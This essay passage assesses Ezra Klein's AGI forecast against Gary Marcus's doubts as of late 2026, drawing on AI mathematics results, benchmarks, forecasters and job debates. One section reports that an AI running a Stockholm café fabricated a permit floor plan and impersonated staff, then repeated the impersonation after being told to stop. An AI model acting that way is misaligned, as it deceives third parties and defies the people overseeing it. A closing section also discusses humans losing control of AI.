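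Marcus also questioned whether being first would matter as much as Buchanan supposed. He asked whether a six-month lead would become permanent by producing a weapon nobody could copy, or would just add a little to GDP. He expected rivals to copy almost immediately anything that could be done with large language models. This is one of his best objections. If he is right about copying, the case for racing China is weak whenever AGI arrives, even if it arrives in 2027.

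The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wanted people to spend less time on AGI. It argued that the idea excuses governments from dealing with present harms and makes technologists the experts on everything. Nurses should have a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents in whether schools use facial recognition, but their knowledge seems to count for little if a machine will soon know better. The institute compared the present push with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, and which failed even by its own standards. The politics are very similar, but the programme never produced anything that people used as widely as ChatGPT, so its failure is weak evidence about whether today's approach will work.

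The AI Now Institute cited Klein's episode as an example of the feeling that government will have to be taken apart and rebuilt for AGI. Klein did describe that feeling, but three days later he told Tyler Cowen that he wanted to see working systems before any mass firings. He had also pressed Buchanan to say what the government needed to do, so he was not offering it an excuse.

Read wanted journalists to drop the term "AGI" because it could mean a superintelligence, a computer that does office jobs, or the moment when AI companies stop losing money. One of the few checkable definitions was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which according to The Information set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits. More fundamentally, Read objected that the term reduces a gradual process to a single deadline, before which people can only prepare and after which they have no control. A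 month later he told CJR that AI might turn out to be the next printing press or internet, and that reporters who announce AGI help the companies raise money.

He is right that people use "AGI" too loosely, and Buchanan's "almost any" leaves plenty of room for argument. But even without the term, people choosing a degree or running a pension fund would still want to know whether AI will be able to do most office jobs in three years or thirty. AI could also improve gradually and still get there quickly.

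### Listeners

Few listeners wrote about the episode online, and they were self-selected, so their posts don't show what the audience as a whole thought. In *The Advent Of AGI/ASI*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one poster had heard rumours that the American government was expecting AGI and asked what it would look like. The poster suggested that it might take care of everyone or eliminate them. One reply began by warning that Klein was a "technoenthusiast".

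A technology worker and self-described Luddite, commenting under Read's essay, said Buchanan had no plan because neither he nor his colleagues really believed that world-changing AI was coming. That is possible, but people often fail to prepare for things they do expect, as when they put off writing a will. A commenter on another forum was very sceptical that the labs were about to build AGI, but thought it unreasonable to put the chance of superintelligence by 2028 below 10 percent, and considered a 10 percent chance enough to justify drastic action.

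Belshaw, who blogs about technology, found the episode particularly interesting because, as Klein had stressed, no AI lab was paying Buchanan. News of Buchanan's work for Anthropic came later. Belshaw cared less about when AGI would arrive than about surveillance and jobs, which he thought AI was already affecting. His two teenagers were growing up with location sharing, number-plate cameras and read receipts, and regarded them as normal.

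## How does the forecast stand in December 2026?

No deadline for Klein's forecast has passed. In March 2025 he expected AGI within two to three years, which means between March 2027 and March 2028. The looser version, that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, runs until January 2029. Marcus put the chance of AGI at "almost zero" over the same two to three years.

Klein is harder to score because he gave no probability. Suppose, for illustration, that he meant 70 percent and Marcus meant 2 percent. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If AGI arrives by March 2028, Klein scores 0.09 and Marcus 0.96. If it doesn't, Klein scores 0.49 and Marcus almost zero. On average, the forecast closer to the true chance scores better, which would be Marcus's if that chance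 is below 36 percent and Klein's if it is higher.

### What would count as AGI?

How well the forecast has held up also depends on what counts as AGI, and Klein's definition was stricter than Buchanan's. Some people think AGI is already here. The Ezra Klein Show's notes for a February 2026 episode list an essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang called "2026: This is AGI". According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, when OpenAI released that model in September, the press reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had announced the era of human-level AI. But the remark noze quotes, "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", is about a single test.

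The answer also depends on whether you count tasks or jobs. If a job consists of 20 tasks and an AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it will finish all 20 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming its errors are independent. Someone who counts tasks could then say AGI has arrived, even though an employer who needs the whole job done would still be hiring people.

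### What AI can do

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A straight row gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with at most n^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero (OpenAI 2026). The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

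Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a sequence of increasingly large number systems that contain many more numbers of absolute value 1. Adding such a number to a point moves it exactly one unit, so more of these numbers produce more pairs of points one unit apart.

Most of the tools for the disproof already existed. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and traces its crucial ideas to earlier number theorists. One new idea was to let the number system grow without limit instead of keeping it fixed.

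This result bears on a doubt Marcus raised in 2025, when he wrote that AI was a "long, long, long way" from the originality of top human scientists and would not replace the best humans within a few years. Fourteen months later, an AI solved a problem that, according to the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about. The mathematician Arul Shankar said the proof showed that AI models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself, as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports.

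In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin was less sure that the proof showed originality. The model had worked methodically through possible ways to disprove the conjecture until one succeeded. Few humans had tried to disprove it, because most experts believed it was true. He would have been more impressed by a flash of insight. But he said that human mathematicians usually apply familiar tools to new problems too, so it is hard to call the model unoriginal without saying the same of most of them.

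Wiblin was also surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but his remark was soon out of date. By October, OpenAI had released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the best earlier bound of 240. Marcus was wrong about originality in mathematics, though AI could still lag in fields where it takes years to tell whether an idea is good.

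Test scores rose just as fast. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the others, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8 percent on the revised version.

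ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles Klein cited in January 2025, tests how efficiently a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model had effectively reached human parity on it. OpenAI had changed two settings for that run, and scores depend heavily on the setup. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. Even the lower score is strong evidence against Marcus's claim that AI can't apply what it learns to new cases, although these environments are much tidier than most workplaces.

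Marcus's doubt about hallucination has held up better. OpenAI reports that the rate on its internal hallucination test fell from 12.2 percent with its previous model to 4.2 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But the company says the test covers false claims the model makes about its own abilities, so it doesn't measure how often the model gets facts about the world wrong.

### Messy work

AI does much worse when a task has no clear instructions and no quick way to check the result. Wiblin considers this the best argument against near-term AGI. One of his examples is Mona, an AI that the company Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application. It impersonated a member of Andon's staff to apply for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's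 name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so a simulation offers a fairer comparison. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Typical results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the test's creators think a good human player would make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task about 3 percent of the time.

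These results are from July or earlier, and stronger models have come out since. On AutomationBench, a test of professional work, OpenAI's score rose from 18.1 percent with its previous model to 41.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. That is fast progress, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more often than it succeeded.

AGI as Buchanan defines it had not arrived by December 2026. Running a small business is an ordinary cognitive job, so a system that can't do it reliably falls short of "almost any" task. But AI has improved much faster than Marcus's "almost zero" suggested, and 15 months remain before March 2028.

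AI has also increased coding activity more than software releases, by up to 180 percent compared with 30 percent, according to a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Those figures would fit if writing code took a little over a third of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. People usually attribute the gap to slow diffusion, but it is also a clue about AI's abilities, since AGI should be able to help with the rest of the work too.

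### The forecasters

Forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly since Klein's interview. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin says the evidence of early 2026 made him expect AGI about a year earlier than he had before. He quotes Paul Christiano, whom Klein had cited in 2023, as writing in March that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends".

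In November 2026, two researchers still disagreed about how likely AI was to become more competent than any human expert before 2029. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said more than 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

They disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to reach that point in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Better systems would find more efficient ways to build still better ones, even without more chips, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence for this, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Wiblin describes a similar doubt. Researchers also need computing power for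 their experiments, so a company could replace its whole staff with AI and only double the speed of its research.

Erdil's 20 percent would favour Marcus in the scoring above, and Kokotajlo's figure would favour Klein. But both men were forecasting whether AI would outdo every human expert, which is harder than reaching AGI, and their deadline is about ten months later than March 2028. It is therefore reasonable to favour either Klein's forecast or Marcus's.

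### Klein on jobs

Klein still thought AI was improving quickly in 2026. *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (Ezra's Bookshelf, 2026) reproduces his description of a February interview with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which he saw "few signs" that AI was close to a plateau. But he said it wasn't clear that the new agents made people meaningfully more productive. According to Lux Capital, he and Clark debated at an event whether AI would bring economic growth of 3 or 30 percent, and both placed themselves towards the lower end.

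In May, Klein challenged the prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*. He pointed out that American unemployment was 4.3 percent in March 2026, almost the same as six years earlier. He relied partly on the economist Alex Imas, who argues that when technology makes one thing plentiful, something else becomes scarce and valuable. As people get richer, they spend more on services where the person providing them matters, such as tutors who know their children. For example, there are more baristas than ever, even though coffee machines made espresso easy to make at home.

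Klein also argued that falling costs can increase demand. When steam engines became more efficient in the nineteenth century, Britain burned more coal because people found new uses for cheap power. The first electronic spreadsheet did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days, yet the number of accountants quadrupled over the next 40 years because more people wanted their services.

Klein thought AI was more likely to take some jobs than most jobs, and worried that losing only some might be harder to handle. The government would have to restructure the economy if 80 million workers lost their jobs, but if 8 million did, it might offer them a few months of unemployment insurance and blame them for their misfortune. It had done little for the roughly 2 million who lost work to competition with China.

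There is a good case that this column conflicts with expecting AGI. Spreadsheets did the arithmetic and left the judgement to accountants, so when demand for accounting grew, people had to do the extra work. AGI could do the judgement too, so new demand might mean more work for AI instead. The coal example has the same problem. It suggests that people will use more machine intelligence as it gets cheaper, but not that they will employ more people.

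Imas's argument holds up better because it is about what people want from one another, so it would still apply if machines could do everything. Klein can also consistently expect AGI by 2028 and doubt that mass unemployment will soon follow. AGI as Buchanan defined it covers only cognitive tasks, so it needn't replace plumbers, and employers could take decades to adopt it. But Klein's examples of spreadsheets and coal mostly support a forecast about powerful tools that still need people to use them. He also wrote that he didn't "totally discount" full automation, since AI might replace people where earlier tools had helped them.

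### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Klein cited in 2025, make the most developed argument for a slow transition. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products, deciding to use them and spreading them through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control.

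Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who were drawn to the idea because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute it. The speed of adoption is a bigger challenge. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Wiblin, so at least some businesses were clearly not waiting decades to adopt AI.

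Klein interviewed Narayanan in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show released on 9 October. In the description, he asks whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or something closer to earlier technologies, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "extremely influential". Klein could accept the essay's account of how AI spreads and keep his forecast, since AI might reach human ability in 2028 and take another 20 years to change most workplaces. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, and nine days after the episode Klein published a column about how people might lose that control.

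### The button

In that column, "Would You Press This Button?", Klein imagined a button that would bring new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In return, something else would advance so far beyond you that you would barely understand the world, and you could never take back control. He wrote that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) describes Klein's answer as "a troubled maybe-not". Klein feared that people would hand over their lives through individually sensible decisions, because companies and governments that refused would lose to those that didn't.

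Klein no longer had to rely on calls from insiders to argue that AI could outthink experts, at least in some fields. He now had examples he lacked in 2025. His father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems had solved central problems in his father's field in an afternoon. In a physics study Klein described, an AI correctly kept attributing the errors to the physicists.

Fondacaro, who has worked in law and psychology, replied that most people already depend on things they don't understand. Patients can't explain how an MRI machine works, but society controls such machines through regulation, licensing and legal liability. He thought people's sense of control depended more on having a say at work and in the institutions they deal with. He also cited a study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, which found that their decisions improved after AI surpassed them.

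He is right that no one person has to understand everything. But regulating an MRI machine still requires some people who understand it, and Klein worried about a world in which nobody understands the technology. The Go study is encouraging about what people can learn from better systems, but learning from a system is different from controlling it. A regulator deciding whether to trust an AI's advice on a power grid would still need a way to check that advice.
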